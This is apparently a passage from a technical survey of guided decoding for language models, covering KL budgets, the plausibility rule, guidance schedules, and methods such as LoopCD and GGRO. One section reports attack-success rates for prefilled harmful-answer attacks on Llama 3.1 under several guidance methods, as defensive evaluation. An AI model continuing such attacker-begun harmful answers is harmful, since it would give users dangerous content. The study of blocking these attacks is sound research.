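| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
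|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The penalty helped on all three sets. But on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty, so these results reflect OASST's weakness on those problems as much as the benefit of caution. The penalty might discard some of the useful information in a better reward model's scores. The prediction target also mattered. The best GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 was 81.0% when the network learned to predict the reward model's internal state, but 74.9% when it learned to predict the output of a random network, a common technique in reinforcement learning.

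### From whole responses to tokens

HedgeTune, InferenceTimePessimism and caution were all tested on whole responses, where the number of responses needed limits the damage. Reaching 10 nats with Best-of-Poisson takes about 60,000 responses on average, so few users would get there by accident. With token-level guidance, a user can reach 10 nats in a single pass by raising λ.

A single labelled pool would not be enough for HedgeTune with token-level guidance. With whole responses, changing the setting only changes how often each response in the pool is chosen, so the same labels work for every setting. Changing the weight in token-level guidance produces new text, and the finished text's score may even fall as λ rises, as it did in the ARGS sweep. The experimenter therefore has to generate and judge new samples at each weight.

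Coverage is also harder to control than KL divergence, because C multiplies across tokens while KL divergence adds. If C is 1.1 at every step, it reaches about 200,000 after 128 tokens, so any reasonable limit for the whole text requires C to stay very close to 1 at each token. Weights that grow linearly with the score at each step would still prevent one overrated token from dominating, but the guarantees for whole responses wouldn't carry over.

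Caution would need a predictor trained on fragments, and the program would have to run it for every candidate token. Because the candidates share a prefix, much of the penalty would cancel when they are compared. The penalty could steer the text away from a strange next token, but once the whole prefix had become strange, it would be similar for every candidate and would do little to distinguish them.

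### Choosing the weight

A KL budget is the cheapest way to set λ, because it requires no judgments of quality. At each step the program already has the base and guided probabilities of every candidate, so it can compute the KL divergence exactly and add it up over the text. The comparison should use the same top-k or nucleus filter and the same temperature for both distributions. Otherwise the total includes drift that has nothing to do with guidance. (Greedy decoding needs a different check, since its divergence doesn't follow from λ in the same way.)

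At low guidance weights λ, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of λ. If λ = 1 gives 0.5 nats per response and the budget is 8 nats, λ = 4 is a reasonable first guess. The divergence still needs to be measured at λ = 4, because a rare token can become dominant between the two weights and make it jump. The spread across prompts matters too, since an average of 8 nats may include some responses at 2 and others at 30.

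The error bound helps to set the budget. A judge rates a few hundred unguided responses on the scorer's scale, and the differences between the judge's ratings and the scorer's give a rough estimate of σ. The 10 nats that Mudgal and colleagues allow would let the error grow by up to 4.5σ, so a smaller gain in score could be entirely error. A few hundred responses are too few to reveal rare errors, so the real σ may be several times larger. The resulting budget is an upper limit for the search, and the best weight may use much less of it.

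Finding the best weight requires judgments from people or a held-out model. The experimenter doubles the weight at each step, has the judge compare guided with unguided responses to the same prompts, and picks the weight at which the guided responses do best. The result can depend heavily on the judge. When Wang and colleagues tested ARGS, the guiding reward gave its highest scores at a much higher weight than GPT-4 did.

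With 300 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so several neighbouring weights will often look equally good. The smallest of them is the safest choice because it has the lowest KL divergence from the base model and gives the scorer's rare errors the least influence. The winning weight also needs a second test on new prompts, because the highest of several noisy results is usually an overestimate. A new scorer, a new base model or a large increase in response length requires a new search.

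## Can restricting tokens or varying the guidance preserve fluency?

Restricting the candidates to tokens that the base model finds plausible limits the damage that one step of guidance can do, however high the weight. Varying the weight from step to step can also help, mainly when the scores are more reliable at some steps than at others. But lowering the weight also makes text more fluent, so either method improves the trade-off between reward and fluency only if it gives more fluent text than any constant weight does at the same reward.

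### A ceiling on each step

The plausibility rule allows a token only if its base probability is at least α times that of the most probable token. If α is 0.1 and the most probable token has a probability of 0.70, the cutoff is 0.07.

Write p_max for the top token's base probability. Every allowed token has a base probability of at least α × p_max, so for any guided distribution π over the allowed tokens

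KL = Σ π(z) log π(z) + Σ π(z) log( 1/π_ref(z) ) ≤ log( 1/(α × p_max) )

The first sum is never positive, because no probability exceeds 1. The second is an average of terms that never exceed the right-hand side. This ceiling doesn't depend on λ or the scores, so it holds at any weight and for any scorer.

In the three-token example from the second section, the base probabilities are 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the scores are 0, 0.2 and 1. With α = 0.1, the rule removes the rare token. At λ = 10, the other two then have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and the KL divergence is 0.46 nats, compared with 4.48 without the rule. With the rule, the divergence can't exceed 1.24 nats however large λ is, because that is its value when the middle token is always chosen.

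Whether this restriction shifts the frontier depends on the rare token's true value. If the token is worthless, restricted guidance has an expected true value of 0.15, while unrestricted guidance never gets much above 0.07 at any weight. If the token's score is accurate, the restriction does harm, because unrestricted guidance at λ = 3 reaches an expected value of 0.21 with 0.29 nats, compared with 0.15 and 0.46 nats under the restriction.

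The ceiling applies to each step, so the total allowed grows with the length of the text. With α = 0.1 and a top token at 0.5, the ceiling is 3.0 nats per step, or 383 nats over 128 tokens. The rule can therefore exclude an absurd token but can't prevent a slow drift, such as the overuse of one acceptable word. It also doesn't preserve the base model's ranking of the allowed tokens. The top token's lead over any of them is at most log(1/α), or 2.3 nats, so a weighted score advantage of 2.3 is enough to cancel that lead.

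### Sure and unsure predictions

Top-k and nucleus sampling also restrict the candidates but adapt differently to the base model's confidence. The table compares the three filters on made-up predictions. Each cell gives the number of tokens allowed and the largest KL divergence that guidance could cause, which occurs when the scorer rates the least probable allowed token far above the others.

| Base model's prediction | Top 20 | Nucleus, p = 0.95 | Plausibility rule, α = 0.1 |
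|---|---|---|---|
| Sure: one token at 99%, 100 at 0.01% each | 20 tokens, 9.2 nats | 1 token, 0.01 nats | 1 token, 0.01 nats |
| One favourite: one token at 60%, 40 at 1% each | 20 tokens, 4.6 nats | 36 tokens, 4.6 nats | 1 token, 0.5 nats |
| Unsure: 100 tokens at 0.8% each, 20,000 at 0.001% each | 20 tokens, 4.8 nats | 15,100 tokens, 11.5 nats | 100 tokens, 4.8 nats |

When the base model puts nearly all its probability on one token, top-k still admits 19 others that are almost certainly wrong. At the weight of 300 in the RAD toxicity sweep, a reward difference of 0.03 would bring one of them level with the right token. Nucleus sampling handles this case well, but when the probability is spread over many tokens, it has to admit very unlikely ones to reach 95% of the total. The plausibility rule avoids both problems, but in the middle row it discards every alternative to the most likely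 token, even though those alternatives together have 40% of the probability.

The rule can also keep tokens that the other two exclude. In the soup example, it keeps "delicious" because the token's probability of 0.09 is above the cutoff of 0.067.

### What the rule does in contrastive decoding

The plausibility rule comes from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*. Their method compares a large language model, the expert, with a small one from the same family, the amateur. Both tend to repeat themselves and lose the thread, but the amateur does so more, so the score for a token is

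log p_expert − log p_amateur

The method picks tokens by this score alone, as guided decoding with the expert as the base model would if the score had infinite weight. Only the plausibility rule, with α = 0.1, keeps the text close to what the expert would write.

Li and colleagues give two examples of what goes wrong without this rule. In a passage about Barack Obama's birth, "1961" is a correct continuation with an expert probability of 0.1, while "NetMessage" makes no sense. The expert gives "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the amateur gives it 8 in 100 trillion, so its score is 10.6, higher than the score of "1961" or any other plausible token. The rule excludes it. The second failure occurs when the right token is obvious. After the fragment "unic", both models give about 99% to the ending that makes "unicorn", so its score is only 0.0006, well below the scores of bad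 continuations. The rule excludes every token except this ending.

In tests on news, Wikipedia and stories, people judging coherence preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling. Its text was somewhat more repetitive, with an n-gram product of 0.83 against 0.94 on stories with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. With a 13-billion-parameter expert, the gap narrowed to 0.89 against 0.93. These comparisons test the score and the rule together, so the token examples are clearer evidence for the rule itself. Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, found that people preferred contrastive search to contrastive decoding in all three domains tested, although it scored lower on MAUVE. The plausibility rule therefore makes an extreme weight usable but does not necessarily give the best text.

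The rule also can't break a loop once it has started. With α = 0.1, a token with a base probability above 91% is the only one allowed. Repetition raises the probability of the repeated words, as the fourth section described, so a long enough loop could exclude every token except the one that continues it. In contrastive decoding, the amateur model's stronger tendency to repeat should make loops less likely to begin.

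### When no allowed token serves the goal

Every restriction risks removing the tokens that the user wants, as probably happened with 20 candidates after hostile openings in the RAD sentiment sweep. Sometimes later tokens can make up for this. If "cold" is the only allowed token after "The soup was", the scorer may still be able to choose "but" next and steer the sentence towards a compliment. But if the requirement is strict, later tokens may not help. In the test that banned the letter e, the plausibility rule might allow only an ending that contains e after "hamburg", and the program would then have to delete tokens to recover.

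Lowering α admits more tokens but raises the ceiling, by 2.3 nats at every step when α goes from 0.1 to 0.01. Choosing α therefore involves much the same trade-off as choosing λ. Restriction is most useful when the scorer makes its worst errors on improbable tokens and the goal can be met in many plausible ways, as with a cheerful tone. It is least suitable for goals that need particular unlikely words.

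### When a varying weight should help

A short calculation shows when a varying weight can beat a constant one. Suppose each step contributes independently to the reward, and the scorer's errors at each step are normal and independent of true value. As in the third section, a weight of λ then raises the true reward at a step by λ × Var(r), at a cost of λ² × (Var(r) + Var(e))/2 nats. For a fixed total KL divergence, the total gain is largest when the weight at each step is proportional to

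Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(e))

which is the share of the score's variance that reflects true value.

If this share is the same at every step, the best schedule is a constant weight, even when some steps matter far more than others. Guidance at an unimportant step raises r only slightly, but it also adds little KL divergence from the unguided model. A varying weight helps when the scorer's reliability varies. Suppose Var(r) is 1 at each of two steps, while Var(e) is 0 at one and 3 at the other. A constant weight of 1 raises the expected total of r by 2, with a KL divergence of 2.5 nats. Weights of 2 at the reliable step and 0.5 at the other raise it by 2.5 with the same divergence.

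In real decoding, steps affect one another, and KL divergence is not the same as fluency. Still, the calculation is a reason to doubt any schedule that doesn't apply more guidance where the scores, or the guidance method itself, can be trusted.

### Skipping the start of an image

The best evidence that timing matters comes from image generation. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) applied classifier-free guidance only at middle noise levels and used the ordinary conditional model at the others. They searched for the best guidance scale both with and without this limit. The table gives the FID (lower is better) on 512 × 512 ImageNet images, with the best scale γ in brackets.

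| Model | Guidance at every step | Guidance in the middle only |
|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 (γ = 1.4) | 1.68 (γ = 2.1) |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 (γ = 1.2) | 1.40 (γ = 2.0) |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 (γ = 1.5) | 2.40 (γ = 2.5) |

EDM2-XXL needed guidance at only 6 of its 32 steps. Results also became less sensitive to the exact scale.

At the start of sampling, when the image is almost pure noise, guidance pushed different samples towards a few similar compositions. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues illustrate this with one-dimensional data and exact predictions. At γ = 6, applying guidance at every step almost eliminated one of two clusters, and switching it off at high noise restored that cluster. Because the predictions contain no error, the loss comes from the approximation that classifier-free guidance makes. Guidance had little effect at low noise, so skipping it there mainly saved computation.

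Limiting guidance to an interval of noise levels improves the trade-off between precision, which measures how many samples look realistic, and recall, which measures how much of the real images' variety the samples cover. Across a range of guidance scales, limited guidance gave better recall at similar precision, which lowering a constant scale could not match. The best interval is less certain because it depends on the metric. For EDM2-XXL, FID was best with guidance at noise levels from 0.19 to 1.61, while a similar measure computed with a newer vision model was best at 0.60 to 5.00.

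Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried several smooth curves that weakened guidance towards both ends of the interval, but none worked better than using full guidance inside the interval and no guidance outside it. They also tried switching guidance on or off at one step at a time. This consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that the harm builds up over consecutive steps. Testing whole intervals is therefore a better way to find the right steps.

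### Learned schedules for diffusion language models

Text diffusion models also write in many steps, but the best timing for guidance seems to depend on the task. For paraphrasing, a linear fade did better than a constant scale in Buzzard's experiments, at least at its peak. In *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (May 2026), Zhou and Van de Cruys tried to learn the schedule instead of designing it.

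A small network set the guidance weight, w = γ − 1, to a value between 0 and 3 at intervals while LLaDA generated text. It based each choice on features such as the share of tokens still masked, progress on the task and LLaDA's confidence. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based only on the finished text. Its choices were then averaged over many runs to get one schedule per task, so the final schedule doesn't adapt to the text being generated.

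The table shows results with 60 steps. The constant scale is the best one found for each task. The rising and falling schedules change w linearly between 0 and 3, and the middle-heavy one peaks at 3 halfway through. Perplexity is measured with GPT-2.

| Schedule | Include 10 keywords | Perplexity | Required length | Perplexity | Negative to positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 71.4% | 61 | 76.0% | 302 | 32.8% | 137 |
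| Rising | 73.8% | 62 | 85.4% | 375 | 38.0% | 301 |
| Falling | 66.2% | 89 | 65.6% | 397 | 27.0% | 99 |
| Middle-heavy | 73.8% | 65 | 78.0% | 295 | 38.6% | 163 |
| Learned | 74.6% | 56 | 92.8% | 206 | 40.2% | 110 |

Fading guidance out is not a safe default, because it did worse than constant guidance on both measures in the keyword and length tasks. In the sentiment task, it lowered perplexity but also produced fewer positive sentences, so it may only have had the same effect as weaker constant guidance.

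The learned schedules for keywords and length rose in the first half of generation and then fell, while those for sentiment started high and declined. Zhou and Van de Cruys suggest that the model has to set the sentiment early, whereas keywords and length depend on structure that emerges later. This is reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

The length result looks like a real shift of the frontier, because the learned schedule beat every other schedule by wide margins on both success and perplexity. The evidence is weaker for keywords, where success improved by only 3 points and perplexity by 5 over the constant scale. On all the tasks, GPT-2 perplexity was part of both the training reward and the final test. People did not rate the results, and the comparison includes only one constant scale per task.

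Samples from the learned schedule show less repetition. With 30 steps, the constant scale produced "flooding flooding flooding meaning meaning" in the middle of a sentence about a ship. The learned schedule avoided this, although its sentence included "a long and dangerous hole in the hole". For the keyword task, adding steps improved fluency more than learning a schedule did. Learning a schedule for 30 steps lowered perplexity from 108 to 88, while doubling the steps with a constant scale lowered it to 61.

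### Guiding only the first tokens

When a model writes text from left to right, the early steps may be the most worth guiding. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared a version of Llama 3 8B tuned on human preferences with the model it started from. The KL divergence between their next-token predictions was high for the first tokens of a response and fell as the response went on.

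They tested two ways of using this pattern. One samples the first t tokens from the tuned model and the rest from the original. The other computes the KL divergence between the two models at every token and samples from the tuned model only if the divergence exceeds a threshold b. Over 1,000 instructions, both methods gave a better trade-off between reward and total KL divergence than ordinary guidance, which puts a constant weight on the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

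The calculation above suggests this is because many small changes late in a response add to the KL divergence, with little benefit if the later differences between the models contain more noise than useful preference. Another experiment by Qi and colleagues partly supports this. A reward model trained on only the first 40% of each answer ranked pairs of answers correctly 76.4% of the time, against 75.9% for one trained on full answers. But its accuracy on ordinary chat was 70%, down from 81%, and gains on reasoning questions offset that drop. Later text may therefore matter more in conversation than the overall figure suggests.

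Early guidance also needs a scorer that works on short fragments. Xie and colleagues found that ordinary reward models are barely better than chance after five tokens. Applying all the guidance to the first tokens could therefore work badly with a reward model trained on finished answers. Qi and colleagues avoid this problem because their guide is a language model, which predicts the next token from any opening.

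The KL threshold sets the minimum divergence at which the tuned model is used. It doesn't limit drift at a single token, so the tuned model's influence is unrestricted where the two models disagree most. A cap would instead lower λ at any step where the divergence would otherwise be too large. In the three-token example, a cap of 0.3 nats would hold λ at about 3 and the rare token's probability at about 14%. This would reduce the harm from a scorer whose largest score differences are mostly mistakes, but with a reliable scorer, it would weaken guidance where it helps most.

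Qi and colleagues therefore show a shift in the frontier between reward and KL divergence. They did not measure fluency or human preference for the generated texts, so they have not shown that the trade-off between reward and either of these also shifts.

### Easing off when the base model is sure

When the base model is nearly certain of the next token, most other tokens are usually mistakes, and a scorer that doesn't measure fluency may not penalize them. Modest guidance weights rarely change such predictions. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.005, and the second token's score is higher by 1. At a guidance weight of λ = 2, the second token's probability rises only to 3.6%, but at λ = 6 it reaches 67%. Reducing guidance where the base model is nearly certain should therefore matter mainly at high weights.

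An October 2026 study fits this expectation. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, worked with looped transformers, language models that pass the text through the same layers several times before predicting each token. A prediction read off after the first pass is usually worse than the final one. Their method, LoopCD, exaggerates the improvement between the two:

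guided logits = final logits + ω × (final logits − first-pass logits)

This resembles contrastive decoding, with the model's own first pass as the amateur.

On multiple-choice questions, where the model only compares the probabilities of given answers, accuracy peaked near ω = 0.5. When the model had to write its answer, the useful range of ω was only 0.2 to 0.3. At ω = 0.8, the 1.4-billion-parameter model Ouro lost 8 points on grade-school mathematics and 10 on programming, and at 1.0 it lost 20 and 22. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding, since every token of a written answer affects all later ones.

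They then scaled the strength by the gap between the two most probable tokens:

ω = ω_max × (1 − (p₁ − p₂))

The strength is 95% of the maximum when the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.40, and 7% when they are 0.95 and 0.02. Under this rule, written answers kept their gains at maximum strengths from 0.5 to 1.0, where a fixed strength overshot. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, and both guided columns use the strengths selected in preliminary tests.

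| Model and task | No guidance | Fixed strength | Scaled by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 61.9 | 70.6 | 73.3 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 49.6 | 58.3 | 56.9 |
| Ouro-1.4B, HumanEval (code) | 69.5 | 72.0 | 72.6 |
| Ouro-2.6B, GSM8K (mathematics) | 81.3 | 82.3 | 80.4 |
| Huginn with 32 passes, GSM8K | 42.9 | 41.6 | 43.1 |
| Looped-Qwen3, AIME 2024 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 61.0 |

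Scaling guidance by the gap made a high setting safer but did not reliably beat a well-chosen fixed strength. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the two guided results for 2024 differ by less than one problem. On Looped-Qwen3, both kinds of guidance lowered the single-attempt success rate, although the chance of at least one success in ten attempts rose from 83% to 86%. The useful range of strengths also varied by task. For the AIME problems, the Ouro models used a fixed strength of 0.5, above the range that suited the other written answers.

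On multiple-choice science questions, a guidance strength of 0.5 added 6 to 13 points on the fifth of questions where each of four models was least sure, and at most 0.4 points where it was surest. But raising the strength to 1.0 reduced the gain on Ouro-1.4B's least certain questions from 6.4 to 3.9 points. The gap rule applies almost full strength in these cases. Weakening guidance where a model is sure can prevent needless damage there, but it doesn't prevent guidance from being too strong where the choice is close.

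*FourierSampler* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) steers the order in which a diffusion model fills in tokens, not its choice of words. On a mathematics set and a programming set, a fixed weight of 0.4 raised average accuracy from 61.0% to 65.5%. Lowering the weight when the model's confidence was clearly higher at some positions than others raised it to 66.2%, so the fixed weight alone achieved most of the gain.

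This kind of scaling may therefore offer little to users who can tune a fixed strength. It is more valuable when the same setting has to serve many tasks, because it reduces the harm from a poorly chosen setting.

### Stepping in only at uncertain points

The June 2026 paper *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* describes a method, GGRO, that lets the base model generate most tokens without guidance. GGRO measures the entropy of each next-token prediction. Where entropy exceeds a threshold, it uses the reward model's gradient to pick a token to insert, and the base model continues from there to the next uncertain point. It generates a few candidate segments this way and keeps the one with the highest reward. An earlier method called nudging also inserted tokens at uncertain points but took them from a small model already trained to follow instructions.

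The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In the attacks, the model has to continue a harmful answer that the attacker has begun. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored helpfulness. ARGS guides every token, CARDS selects among sampled segments, and SEA uses reward gradients to change the logits directly.

| Method | Successful attacks | Helpfulness | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
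| No guidance | 54.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 8.12 | 51.4% |
| Best of 64 | 34.3% | 8.67 | 52.5% |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 8.41 | 50.3% |
| SEA | 42.2% | 7.34 | 49.9% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 8.75 | 54.0% |

Relying on the base model's own candidates limits how well the attacks can be blocked. After a harmful opening, the model may rarely produce a refusal, so a third of the attacks succeed even when the answer is chosen from 64 candidates. GGRO can insert a token that the base model would hardly ever propose, which the plausibility rule would exclude, but it does so only at uncertain points, where many different continuations are possible. Its advantage was much smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model. In that setup, attacks succeeded 59.4% of the time with GGRO and 60.5% with CARDS, a difference within the margin of error.

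In a test on 100 harmful prompts, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced the share of the text that the program inserted from 16.2% to 9.7%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 25% to 26%. At 2.0, the inserted share fell to 6.3%, but 38% of attacks succeeded. Guidance at the less uncertain positions therefore added little, but skipping too many uncertain ones clearly weakened control.

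SEA scores lower on helpfulness than the unguided model, which fits the view that changing logits throughout the text harms fluency. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* reports that SEA often produces incoherent text. But SEA and GGRO also differ in how they use the gradient and select segments, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Running GGRO with the same gradients at random positions would test that effect more directly.

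GGRO also seemed to resist over-optimization. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew to 48, while its reward kept rising. GGRO's accuracy rose steadily up to eight attempts per segment, and its reward levelled off. Its search may be better directed, or eight attempts may be too few to reach the scorer's worst errors. GGRO's higher accuracy and lower rate of successful attacks are evidence that it makes a better trade-off than the other methods on these tasks, but they are less direct evidence about fluency, which only the helpfulness score measures, and only partly.

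Diffusion language models face an extra problem when guidance acts on several tokens at once, because each token can fit the rest of the text without fitting the others. In *FastGuide*, Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) looked at the two tokens that a model was most confident about at each step and would have filled in together. Reward guidance raised the average number of clashing pairs per response from 1.04 to 2.47, and the share of prompts with at least one clash from 58% to 90%.

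FastGuide fills in tokens one after another and updates the model's predictions each time. If a token's guided probability falls below a threshold, FastGuide leaves the position masked and returns to it later with fresh guidance. It reuses one reward gradient for a group of tokens, because Thaker and colleagues found that an older gradient changed little at confident positions. The method ran up to 4.4 times as fast as guiding one token at a time, with similar reward scores. It improves speed but stays at roughly the same point on the frontier between reward and fluency. FastGuide also avoids clashes between tokens, and these clashes are a reason not to fill in several guided tokens at once without checking them against each other.
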